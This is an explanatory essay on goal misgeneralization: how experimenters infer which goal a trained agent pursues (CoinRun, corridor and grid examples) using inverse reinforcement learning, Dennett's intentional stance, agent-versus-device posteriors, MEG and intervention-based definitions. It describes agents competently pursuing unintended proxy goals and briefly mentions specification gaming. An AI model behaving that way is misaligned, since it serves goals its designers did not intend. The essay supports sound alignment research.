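# How experimenters attribute goals to trained agents in goal misgeneralization experiments

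## Why good behavior in training does not reveal an agent's goal

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system stays competent in situations unlike its training but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mainly in small game-playing agents, and to a lesser extent in language models. They train an agent where two goals call for the same behavior, test it where the goals call for different behavior, and infer from its behavior in the test which goal it was pursuing.

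Most of the experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent observes its situation and acts, and a *reward function* assigns a score to the outcome. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. The result is a *policy*, the learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is usually a neural network. The designers choose the reward function and the training situations, but nobody writes a goal into the policy.

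After training, the experimenters place the agent in test situations. Any difference between the test and training situations is a *distribution shift*. After a shift, an agent may stop acting competently, for instance by getting stuck in a corner, which is a *capability failure*. Or it may competently pursue the wrong goal. To recognize this second case, an observer has to identify the agent's goal, and its behavior in training is poor evidence of that.

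### A coin at the end of a corridor

An agent might be trained in a corridor of seven cells, numbered from left to right. At each step it can move left, move right or stay. The designers want it to reach a coin (the *intended goal*), so their reward function gives one point for every step the agent spends in the coin's cell. The starting cell varies between training episodes, but the coin is always in cell 7. After enough training, the agent moves right from wherever it starts and stops at cell 7.

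The designers wanted this behavior, but an agent that ignored the coin and headed for the right-hand end of the corridor would behave in exactly the same way. "Reach the end" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that differs from the intended one but earns high reward in training because the two coincide there.

| Situation | Agent's cell | Coin's cell | "Reach the coin" prescribes | "Reach the right-hand end" prescribes |
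|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 1 | 7 | move right | move right |
| Training | 4 | 7 | move right | move right |
| Training | 7 | 7 | stay | stay |
| Coin moved | 4 | 2 | move left | move right |
| Coin moved | 7 | 3 | move left | stay |
| Coin moved | 2 | 5 | move right, stop at 5 | move right, continue to 7 |

More training of the same kind does not help reveal the agent's goal. Suppose another team wanted the agent to be at the end of the corridor and gave it one point for every step in cell 7. As long as the coin lies in cell 7, the two reward functions give the same reward at every step. If both teams started from the same random seed, their training runs would be identical, however long they lasted, and would produce the same policy. Goals like these, which call for the same behavior in every situation observed so far, are *observationally equivalent*.

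The agent and the coin can occupy 49 combinations of cells, and training covers seven of them. In 15 of the remaining 42, the coin is to the agent's right, so both goals call for a move to the right and a single step does not show which goal the agent has. In the other 27, the goals call for different first moves. A test with a moved coin can therefore distinguish the goals only if the coin is well placed and the test runs long enough. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) reports the full-scale version of this test in the video game CoinRun, where the trained agent mostly ignored the moved coin and went on to the end of the level.

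### Two reasons why behavior leaves the reward open

Inferring a goal from behavior is an old technical problem, known as inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning involves finding a good policy for a given reward function, whereas the inverse problem is to find the reward function for which a given policy is optimal. In general, infinitely many reward functions fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two sources of this ambiguity, only one of which further experiments can resolve.

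Here, "environment" means everything about a task except the reward: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Two reward functions are behaviorally equivalent if they have the same optimal policies in every possible environment with the same states.

*Representational unidentifiability* is the ambiguity among behaviorally equivalent rewards. Multiplying any reward function R by a positive number α and then adding a constant c to every state's reward does not change how policies rank. The factor α scales every policy's total equally, and the constant adds the same amount to each, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). The same policies are therefore optimal under R and αR + c. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of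 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in dollars or in cents, and regard the ambiguity as superficial.

They also put constant reward functions under this heading. If a reward function gives every state the same score, every policy is optimal, so any behavior is consistent with it and no series of experiments can rule it out. Their definition of success therefore excludes constant rewards and requires an inference method to recover every other reward function up to a change of units.

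*Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two reward functions prescribe different behavior in some environments, but not in any observed so far. Amin and Singh illustrate it with a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. The observed behavior is consistent with a reward only at x, but also with an additional, smaller reward at another square y that the agent collects whenever a shortest path to x passes through y. Rearranging the walls shows that y does attract the agent, and a further arrangement shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four.

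A new test can remove only this second ambiguity. By definition, behaviorally equivalent rewards agree in every possible environment, so no test can distinguish them. If two rewards are not equivalent, they differ in some environment, and the experimenter has to find it. The corridor goals, "reach the coin" and "reach the end", are not equivalent. Amin and Singh prove that two non-constant reward functions are equivalent exactly when they become identical after rescaling to run from 0 to 1. The corridor goals already run from 0 to 1 over the 49 combinations of cells, and they assign different scores to 12 of them.

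Amin and Singh's simulations show how little an agent's behavior in a single environment can reveal about its rewards. On a grid of 100 squares, they gave one square a reward of 10, five squares a reward of 1 and the rest nothing, then tried to recover these values from an agent's behavior in one maze. Even with the most favorable choice among 100 random mazes and several settings of the method, the estimate was off by more than 5 points on its worst square. An experimenter with complete freedom to redesign the environment could do far better, using a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the number of states. The experimenter would offer the agent a choice between a given state for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and adjust the odds until the agent switches. A follow-up by Amin, Jiang and Singh, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017),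 notes that if there is only one task, the ambiguity remains even when a human acts alongside the learner to clear up its uncertainty about the reward.

These results apply only partly to trained agents. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally and keeps the same reward function in every environment. In a goal misgeneralization experiment, the experimenters don't know whether either assumption holds. Amin and Singh's agent also already has a goal that the observer is trying to identify, whereas in the corridor the training data don't determine which policy will emerge. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, attribute the outcome to the model's inductive biases (its built-in tendency to learn some rules more readily than others) and to chance, such as the random numbers from which training starts. Koch and colleagues accordingly call the two problems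 analogous. They draw on Amin and Singh to explain that goal misgeneralization can arise when an agent first encounters the situations that separate its goal from the intended one at test time.

### When is it legitimate to speak of a goal?

A well-chosen test can separate two candidate goals only if it makes sense to credit the agent with a goal at all. The experimenters draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett to address this question. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asked how a person might predict a chess computer's moves. One could trace the electrical events inside it (the physical stance), or work through its program and assume that the machine runs as designed (the design stance). Both are hopeless in practice with a good chess computer, and the opponent does better to ask what move would be most rational, given the aim of winning and the position on the board (the *intentional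 stance*).

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes a procedure for predicting what a system will do. The predictor first treats the system as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what desires it ought to have. Finally, the predictor expects the system to act to further those desires in light of those beliefs. For example, if a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, anyone can predict which way it will go without knowing anything about its brain or its history in mazes.

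On Dennett's view, attributing beliefs and desires to something is justified when it lets an observer predict what they could not predict before. Without this condition, the method would work for anything, a worry Dennett raised himself using the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that the lectern believes it is at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everybody already knew that, and the beliefs and desires were chosen to fit. Dennett adds that observers are free to choose whether to adopt this stance, but how well it then predicts is an objective fact.

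The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed a further condition in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*. His example is an animal that seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. A physiologist would find nothing that unites these episodes and sets them apart from the animal's other behavior, but the description "it is seeking food" does unite them. A simple thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so there is little for a goal to unite.

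Koch and colleagues include the predictive criterion in the definition of their central term, *behavioral objective*. An agent's behavioral objective is the goal that an observer attributes to it because that goal fits its behavior, but an agent has one only if describing it as pursuing the goal helps predict what it does. This excludes agents that move at random. Without this condition, every system would have an objective, even a brick, because a reward of one point for whatever the system does and zero for anything else would fit its behavior.

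None of this requires a goal stored inside the agent. In 1971 Dennett wrote that his definition does not say such systems really have beliefs and desires, only that ascribing them helps to explain and predict behavior. By 1981 he held that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to being a believer. In both texts, he bases the attribution on the success of the predictions. He distinguishes a real pattern in behavior, visible from the intentional stance, from a second pattern inside the head that produces the first and roughly mirrors its structure. He thought some version of the second would probably turn up in people, but he regarded that as a separate empirical claim, which one can doubt without doubting the first pattern. Shah and colleagues likewise define a goal without requiring an internal representation of it or a "desire" to pursue it.

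Dennett also accepted that two rival interpretations may predict a system's behavior about equally well, in which case we cannot use its behavior to choose between them. He expected this to matter little for humans, who are connected to the world in so many ways that few alternative interpretations fit their behavior. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, that a longer coded message is less likely to have two unrelated decipherments. A thermostat, by contrast, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if wired differently, and nothing in its own workings makes temperature its "goal". Agents trained in a simple game seem closer to the thermostat, which is a reason to expect that more than one interpretation will fit their behavior in any single test.

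### Ideal, design and revealed objectives

To decide whether the observer's verdict describes a failure, someone must compare it with what the designers wanted. Shah and colleagues use a scheme from Ortega and colleagues that distinguishes three objectives. The *ideal objective* is the description of good behavior that the designers have in mind. The *design objective* is what they use to build the system, here the reward function. The *revealed objective* is the one that best describes what happens.

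Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a robot that has to carry a mug across a room. Ideally, it arrives in reasonable time and breaks nothing. The design might be a formula that rewards the robot for keeping away from other objects and subtracts points for being slow or putting the mug in the wrong place. The revealed specification is what the robot actually does when it runs.

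A gap between the ideal and the design objective leads to *specification gaming*, where the system scores well by doing something nobody wanted, like the boat in a racing game that circled a harbor collecting points and never finished the race. A gap between the design and the revealed objective is *goal misgeneralization*, which can occur even when the specification is correct, as DeepMind (2022) stressed in presenting the work of Shah and colleagues. One way to distinguish them is to check the agent's reward after the shift, which is still high if the agent is gaming its specification but low if its goal has misgeneralized.

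Shah and colleagues depart from the original scheme by attributing goals relative to a setting, so an agent has no single revealed objective. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both describe the agent's behavior in the training corridor, but at most one does when the coin is in cell 2.

The corridor example also shows a weakness in the classification. Suppose the designers had wanted the agent to get the coin but had carelessly written the reward as one point per step in cell 7. Training would have run exactly as before and produced the same agent. If that agent then walked past a moved coin to the end, the failure would be classified as one of specification instead of generalization. The two cases differ only in the rewards assigned to situations that never occurred in training.

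### From "objective robustness" to "goal misgeneralization"

Goal misgeneralization had several earlier names. Koch and colleagues trace the distinction between losing competence and competently pursuing the wrong objective to work from 2019. They also cite an older term, "reward-result gap", for the difference between what designers optimized a model for and what it appears to optimize. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, introduced the terms "capability robustness" and "objective robustness". An agent has capability robustness if it still performs well on its behavioral objective in new conditions, and objective robustness if that objective is in line with the one used in training.

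Koch and colleagues therefore called the failures they produced in 2021 "objective robustness failures". Rohin Shah, who advised them, proposed "goal misgeneralization", and they adopted it in a later version of the paper, partly so that one phenomenon would not have two names. They also wanted to avoid confusion with reward misspecification, which was a risk because "objective" is also the usual word for the function that designers write down. Critics of the new name object that the prefix "mis" treats the designers' goal as the natural reading of the training.

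## Testing whether behavior is better explained by a goal than by a fixed rule

Koch and colleagues held that an agent has a behavioral objective only if assuming it has one helps predict its behavior, but they left observers to judge when it does. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), the later version of their paper, replaced that judgment with a calculation that compares how well a goal explains some behavior with how well a fixed rule does. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) had devised the calculation in *Agents and Devices* to turn Dennett's stances into probabilities.

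### Agents and devices

There are two ways to describe any system that receives inputs and returns outputs step by step. An observer can treat it as a *device* by stating the rule that connects its inputs to its outputs, or as an *agent* by naming a goal and supposing that its outputs serve that goal.

Newton's laws explain a falling stone better than a goal does, because someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola. For a thermostat, the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. The network only reacts to the position on the board, but writing down its rule would mean listing a huge number of apparently arbitrary weights,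 whereas "it wants to win" is short. On this view, a system can count as an agent without planning. This matters for goal misgeneralization because many of the trained policies are also reactive networks.

Orseau and colleagues begin at even odds between the two descriptions. They draw up a collection of possible rules and a collection of possible goals, and give each rule and each goal a *prior*, a weight for how plausible it is before any observation. Each of them makes the observed *trajectory* (the record of what the system observed and did, written τ) more or less probable. The average of these probabilities over all the rules, weighted by the priors, is the *device mixture*, p_dev(τ). The same average over all the goals is the *agent mixture*, p_agt(τ). Bayes' rule then gives the *posterior*, the probability that the system is an agent in light of the trajectory:

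P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

The averaging favors simple explanations. If only one rule among trillions fits the behavior, the device mixture assigns the behavior a low probability because that rule's prior is tiny, even if the rule fits perfectly.

Orseau and colleagues compared the two explanations on a small grid, where an experimenter steered a triangle among walls and four colored balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle follows a fixed rule and responds only to the kind of cell in front of it and its own last move. There are 24 such situations with four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion deterministic rules. The agent explanation assumes that the triangle's goal is to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, they worked out the best moves from every square, then assumed that the agent makes a best move with probability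 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. They averaged over all values of ε from 0 to 1 so that the triangle could still count as an agent if it made some poor moves.

Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the triangle's behavior. Lower scores are better, and a score one point lower means the probability was about 2.7 times higher.

| Behavior of the triangle | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
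|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | device |
| Turns whenever it faces a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | device (probability 0.92) |

The test still classified the triangle that took nearly twice as long as necessary as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach and few other explanations would account for the triangle getting there. It classified the random walk as a device, but only because the agent description fit slightly worse, and neither description fit well. The label "device" therefore covers both systems that follow a clear rule and systems with no discernible pattern.

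### A definition of goal misgeneralization

An agent that pursues the intended goal is still an agent, so Langosco and colleagues needed a further condition. By their definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it earns low reward in the shifted test environment and if p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ) holds on average over the trajectories it produces there. In their notation, the two mixtures are

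p_agt(τ) = Σ_R p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d p_dev(τ | d) η_dev(d)

where R ranges over candidate reward functions, d over devices, and the two η terms are the priors.

Experimenters can find how probable a trajectory is under a device simply by running the device's rule in the environment. For an agent, they need a model of how something with the goal R would behave. Langosco and colleagues mention a popular choice, the maximum entropy model, which makes p_agt(τ | R) proportional to exp(R(τ)), so each extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Experimenters could also train an agent on R and record what it does.

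The same quantities yield a posterior over goals, once it is settled that the policy is an agent:

η_agt(R | τ) ∝ p_agt(τ | R) η_agt(R)

The probability of a goal R after observing the agent's behavior is proportional to how plausible R was beforehand, multiplied by how probable that behavior would be if the agent were pursuing R. The agent's behavioral objective is the R with the highest resulting probability.

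Strictly, the definition does not require this last step. Suppose a test episode ends after 50 steps and the triangle needs 66 to reach the blue balloon. If the blue balloon is the intended goal, the triangle earns no reward, yet the agent mixture still explains its behavior better than the device mixture does, because the triangle is heading for the balloon. The definition would count this slow pursuit of the right goal as goal misgeneralization, a mistake that only the posterior over goals can rule out.

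Orseau himself ran a check of the definition for Langosco and colleagues, on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The candidate goals were every accessible square, plus "the rewarded square, wherever it is". The check used four types of trajectory:

- *In distribution*: the reward stays on its training square, and the agent takes the shortest path there from a random start.
- *Goal misgeneralization*: the reward moves to a random square, but the agent still takes the shortest path to the old one.
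- *Capability failure*: the start moves, and the agent wanders at random for 50 steps. If it happens to cross the path it would have memorized in training, it follows that path to the end.
- *Robust*: the reward moves, and the agent takes the shortest path to its new place.

| Type of trajectory | Agent score | Device score | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
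| Goal misgeneralization | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The scores are again negative logarithms. The formula sorted all four types as intended, but they were easy cases. A short program generated the paths, rather than a trained network, and the misgeneralizing paths imitated what the team had seen its maze agents do. The capability failure also resembles the triangle's random walk, in that the agent and device hypotheses both score poorly and the device hypothesis scores slightly better. Langosco and colleagues report only the probability of being an agent, so the check does not test the posterior over goals.

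The devices in this check, like the triangle, had no information about their position on the grid. The candidates did not include a table with one arrow for each square, which would have reproduced the misgeneralizing path without mentioning a goal. Including such tables would probably not have reversed the verdict, because specifying an arrow for every square on the path takes more information than specifying a single goal square.

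### A walk of ten steps

An example with invented numbers shows what determines the verdict. Suppose a system on a grid takes ten steps in a straight line to a certain square. If the only device considered is one that picks among the four directions at random at each step, it produces this walk with probability 0.25^10, or about one in a million. Suppose also that an agent could have any of 50 squares as its goal, all equally likely beforehand, and that it makes the correct move 97% of the time. The probability that its goal is the final square and that it makes ten correct moves is 1/50 × 0.97^10, or about 0.0147. Other goal squares that fit the walk could only add to this. The agent description therefore makes the walk about 15,000 times more likely than the device description does, and if the two descriptions start out equally likely, the posterior probability of the agent description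 is over 0.9999.

But random movement is a weak alternative to an agent. Suppose the devices are instead four rules, "keep going in one direction" for each direction, and that a device follows its rule 97% of the time. One of the four rules fits the walk, so the walk's probability under the device mixture is 0.25 × 0.737 = 0.184, and the probability that the system is an agent falls to about 0.07.

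The formulas of Orseau and colleagues give different results again. Their device mixture averages over all possible reactions to a situation, so it assigns a repeated move a higher probability each time the move recurs. If the cell ahead is always empty and the system already faces the right way, ten identical moves have probability 1/4 × 2/5 × 3/6 × … × 10/13, or about 0.0035. On the agent side, averaging over ε gives ten correct moves a probability of 1/11, which is then divided by the number of candidate goals.

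| Candidate devices | Candidate goals | p_dev | p_agt | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 50, with 97% correct moves | 0.00000095 | 0.0147 | 0.9999 |
| Four "keep going" rules | 50, with 97% correct moves | 0.184 | 0.0147 | 0.07 |
| All reactions to the cell ahead | 4, with any error rate | 0.0035 | 0.0227 | 0.87 |
| All reactions to the cell ahead | 50, with any error rate | 0.0035 | 0.0018 | 0.34 |

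The walk is the same in every row. The only change from the second-to-last row to the last is that the observer has thought of more goals the agent might have had.

Even a firm verdict of "agent" may say nothing about which goal the agent has. Suppose a coin lies on the square where the walk ends, and that the observer adds "reach the coin" to the list beside "reach that square". The two goals call for the same ten moves, so each gives the walk a probability of 0.737, and their ratio after the walk is exactly what it was before:

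η(coin | τ) / η(square | τ) = η(coin) / η(square)

Adding a 51st goal that also fits the walk strengthens the case for an agent. Two goals out of 51 now fit instead of one out of 50, and the agent mixture nearly doubles, to 0.0289. Something similar happens with the in-distribution trajectories in the check by Langosco and colleagues, where "the old square" and "the rewarded square, wherever it is" are the same place.

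Moving the coin distinguishes between "reach the coin" and "reach the square where the coin was", two goals that had explained the agent's walk equally well. Suppose the coin is now behind the agent, and the agent makes the same ten moves. If its goal is to reach the coin, every move is wrong. An agent that errs 3% of the time, with three wrong directions to choose from, makes any particular wrong move with probability 0.01, so it would make all ten with probability 10^−20. If its goal is to reach the original square, every move is still correct, and the probability of the walk is still 0.97^10, or about 0.737.

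### What the verdict depends on

The invented walk used arbitrary lists of rules and goals, and a principled choice might do better. Orseau and colleagues considered the most general choice, a device mixture that contains every computable rule and gives a rule of length ℓ bits the prior 2^−ℓ. This mixture includes a program that takes any goal and computes how to pursue it. Every agent can therefore be redescribed as a device by adding the length of that program, a fixed number of bits, and the agent description's advantage can never exceed that number.

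A prior that also penalizes rules for their computing time largely removes this problem, but if it doesn't penalize agents for the computing time they spend planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest lowering the prior for agents, for instance by giving a goal of length ℓ the prior 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ. This is a reasonable fix, but nothing in a system's behavior shows that 2 is the right factor.

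The result can depend heavily on which kinds of agent the mixture includes. In one example trajectory, a triangle heads for one balloon and then turns toward another. If the mixture includes only agents with a single fixed goal, the agent score is 92.1 and the device score is 64.5. Lower scores indicate a better fit, so the triangle is classified as a device. If the mixture also includes agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent score drops to 30.3 and the triangle is classified as an agent by a very large margin.

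Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large and complex environments, and that it does not naturally fit systems made up of several agents. On a grid, one can work out the best move toward each of 400 squares. In a video game, the observer would first have to decide which goals to list, then find out how an agent with each goal would play. Each of their training runs took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training one agent for each of 400 goals would take about 12,000 hours, not counting the time needed to estimate the probabilities.

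They therefore did not apply the formula to any of their trained agents. In those experiments, they proposed a behavioral objective that seemed to fit, and considered it enough to show that a plausible one existed. The formal definition explains what such a claim means, but the evidence for the claim still comes from people watching the agent. (Shah and colleagues avoid the calculation with a rival definition, based on what the agent can still do after the shift.)

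The distinction between a goal and a fixed rule matters most when the proposed goal is very simple. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues settled on the goal "move right", but a rule such as "press right, and jump if something is in the way" would produce much the same play. Orseau and colleagues had the same problem with a triangle that turned at walls. The triangle stops seeming purposeful once someone states the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". The rule for CoinRun would have to be longer, since the agent also has to get past enemies and obstacles in levels it has never seen, but it might not be much longer than the goal plus an account of how the agent achieves it.

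Langosco and colleagues tested "move right" against another goal, "move to the wall at the end of the level". They made the end wall permeable, and the agent continued through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This is good evidence that the wall was not the goal. But "move right" is harder to distinguish from a fixed rule, because the agent no longer seems to be heading for any particular place. A level where the agent has to go left first to reach the right-hand end would be a better test. An agent with the goal of getting to the right should take the detour, while one following the rule should get stuck. The maze experiments come closer to this, because the route to a corner of a maze often leads away from it for a while.

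A co-author of the paper later raised a different doubt in an online discussion of the essay *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*. The definition describes an agent's goal as a reward function, which scores states and actions in the game, but any goal inside the agent may be a different type of object. It might concern things in the agent's model of the world that have no counterpart among the game's states. The co-author also thought it "generally sketchy" to extend a reward function beyond the situations met in training, but knew of no alternative definition with smaller flaws. *An observation about Hubinger et al.’s framework for learned optimization* makes the stronger claim that a learned goal always differs in type from the training objective.

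If the definition is meant only to summarize the agent's play, an observer can write that summary as a reward function regardless of how the agent works internally. The mismatch becomes a problem when someone takes the best-fitting reward function, R, to describe what the network represents.

### Measuring how well a goal predicts

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they replace the choice between agent and device with a numerical measure. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a policy by assuming it optimizes a given utility function U (a scoring of outcomes, much like a reward function).

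A poor performer may still have the goal, so they need predictions for every level of skill. For each average score that some policy could attain, they take the policy that attains it and is otherwise as random as possible. This keeps the prediction from assuming anything about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. From this set of predicted policies, written π′, they choose the one that best predicts the observed policy π. The result is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG:

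MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π [ Σ_D ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D) ) ]

The sum runs over the agent's decisions D. Pa_D is the information available at decision D, n_D is the number of options, and E_π is the average over the observed policy's behavior. The first logarithm measures how well the goal-based prediction does, and the second measures how well a uniform random guess does.

In their example, a mouse can see whether a piece of cheese is to its left or its right, and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction also assigns 80% to the side with the cheese. Its average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. A blind guess averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, and MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also has an MEG of 0.69, because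 its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident. The maximum rises with the number of decisions, because each one can add evidence.

Rescaling the utility function or adding a constant to it does not change MEG, so MEG avoids the ambiguity that Amin and Singh compared to counting in dollars or cents. It is also zero, as one would want, for a policy that acts completely at random and for any utility that the system's decisions cannot affect.

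But MEG measures how much better a goal predicts behavior than chance does, whereas the question about CoinRun was whether a goal explains the behavior better than a rule does. A policy that always presses right is the uniquely best policy for some utility functions that reward being further to the right, so it gets the highest possible MEG for them. A high MEG is therefore not evidence against the rule. MEG also can't distinguish between goals that coincide in training, such as "reach the coin" and "reach the end", which have the same MEG in the training corridor.

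MacDermott and colleagues also measured MEG without specifying a goal in advance, by training a small neural network to represent the utility function that best predicts a policy. They used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent toward it. In one experiment, they enlarged the rewarded region from one square to four and measured an optimal policy for each size. MEG for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies would have done well and success was weaker evidence of a goal. MEG for the best-fitting utility function stayed higher, because the optimal policy always went to the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching only those squares fitted it better than the true reward did.

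The score also depends on which variables the utility function can include. If it can include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy has maximal goal-directedness, since some utility function always rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it outputs would therefore tell us little. If the variables leave out what an agent is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and colleagues advise reading MEG as the amount of evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score may only mean a lack of evidence.

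Their caveat about distribution shift is the most relevant to goal misgeneralization. MEG measures how well a goal predicts a policy's actions in the situations the policy actually meets, so two nearly identical policies that take different actions at the very start may end up in different parts of the environment and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues, citing Langosco and colleagues, suggest that interventions might help separate true goals, which predict behavior well across shifts, from spurious ones, which do so in only one set of situations. They leave this for future work.

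### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) had already proposed a definition based on interventions, under which an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

The test of Orseau and colleagues has drawn two complaints. The first is that in very simple settings, such as a single choice between two options, a goal cannot provide a shorter description than the behavior itself. The second is that the test considers only what the system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, its "behavior" is optimal for stopping the flow, and the test might wrongly count it as an agent. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, whereas a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it.

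Kenton and colleagues illustrate their method with a mouse on ice. The mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. It reaches the chosen side with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the mouse finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. The experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about the change. Either change makes left the better choice. If the mouse switches to left, its choice depends on the outcome it leads to.

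A further intervention shows what the mouse values for its own sake, which the experimenter cannot learn by watching it walk to the cheese. If the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, the mouse no longer has any reason to adapt to changes in the ice, because its position mattered to it only as a means to the cheese.

However, the definition is awkward to apply to goal misgeneralization, because it generally does not count a learned policy as an agent. Experimenters freeze the policy after training, so if they then swapped the left and right buttons, it would generally keep pressing the same ones. The CoinRun network could not have detected the swap from its results, because it received only the current image and had no memory of earlier ones. Kenton and colleagues accept this consequence, but they do count the process that trained the policy as an agent. They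 treat a thermostat the same way, since it would not adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

They regard it as an insight that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. This is a problem for identifying a misgeneralized goal, because it attributes the goal to the training process instead of the policy. If the designers put the coin elsewhere during training, the process would presumably produce a policy that goes there. The process adapts to the reward function, but the experimenters want to know about the resulting policy, which walks past the coin. Under the definition, that policy has no goal.

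### Does the answer depend on the observer?

Each of these methods needs someone to choose a list of goals, a set of variables, or a boundary around the system. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, these methods measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an underlying property of the system.

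In one of their cases, the mouse is in a grid without cheese. No way of moving there is better than any other for getting cheese, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing it. They consider the definition of MacDermott and colleagues too permissive for this reason. They grant in a footnote that MEG is zero here, but reply that zero is then also the highest value any behavior could have, so all behaviors are equally directed at the cheese. This objection seems weak if one reads MEG as MacDermott and colleagues recommend, because a zero then means, correctly, that the grid offers no evidence either way. The experimenter needs a different grid, just as the corridor experiment needs a different place for the coin.

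Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. Suppose the mouse reliably goes to the cheese. Its goal might be this piece of cheese or any cheese, eating it now or securing it for later, or just staving off hunger. Any goal described by a list of conditions can be made more specific by adding another condition, and they ask how to tell the two goals apart in general. An experimenter can test any particular pair, for example by offering the mouse a different cheese or one that it can eat only tomorrow. But each test leaves finer distinctions open, and in the windy grid a narrow goal did fit better than the broad one for which the policy was optimal. In CoinRun, moving the coin still leaves "move right", "move right quickly" and "move right as far as the screen shows" as candidates.

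They add that the mathematics becomes unmanageable when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for one piece of cheese and the first moves away from it, the second has to work out whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first expects of the second. The usual experiments on goal misgeneralization involve a single agent in a game, so this problem affects them less than it would affect claims about systems that deal with people.

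In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether any system has agency depends on the observer. They take a system to have agency if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that deciding whether a system meets any of these conditions requires some prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

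Abel and colleagues start from the problem Dennett raised with his example of a lectern, that an observer can attribute some goal to any system. To dismiss such a goal as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, and Abel and colleagues consider the choice of principle arbitrary. They make a similar argument about adaptation. One observer may say that a fixed policy adapts because it gives different outputs for different inputs, while another may say that it doesn't because it always gives the same output for the same input. On this account, Kenton and colleagues refuse to call a frozen policy an agent because of what they count as adapting. Kenton and colleagues themselves say that whether one discovers an agent depends on the choice of variables.

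Abel and colleagues present a philosophical argument and leave the formal proof for later. They establish fairly convincingly that an observer has to choose a frame, but it is less clear that the choice is arbitrary. As they mention, following Dennett, one could prefer the frame with the most predictive or explanatory power. Once the frame is fixed, the result no longer depends on the observer. Given the rules and goals that Orseau and colleagues listed, the triangle that ran in circles does not look like an agent pursuing a balloon, whatever the observer would prefer.

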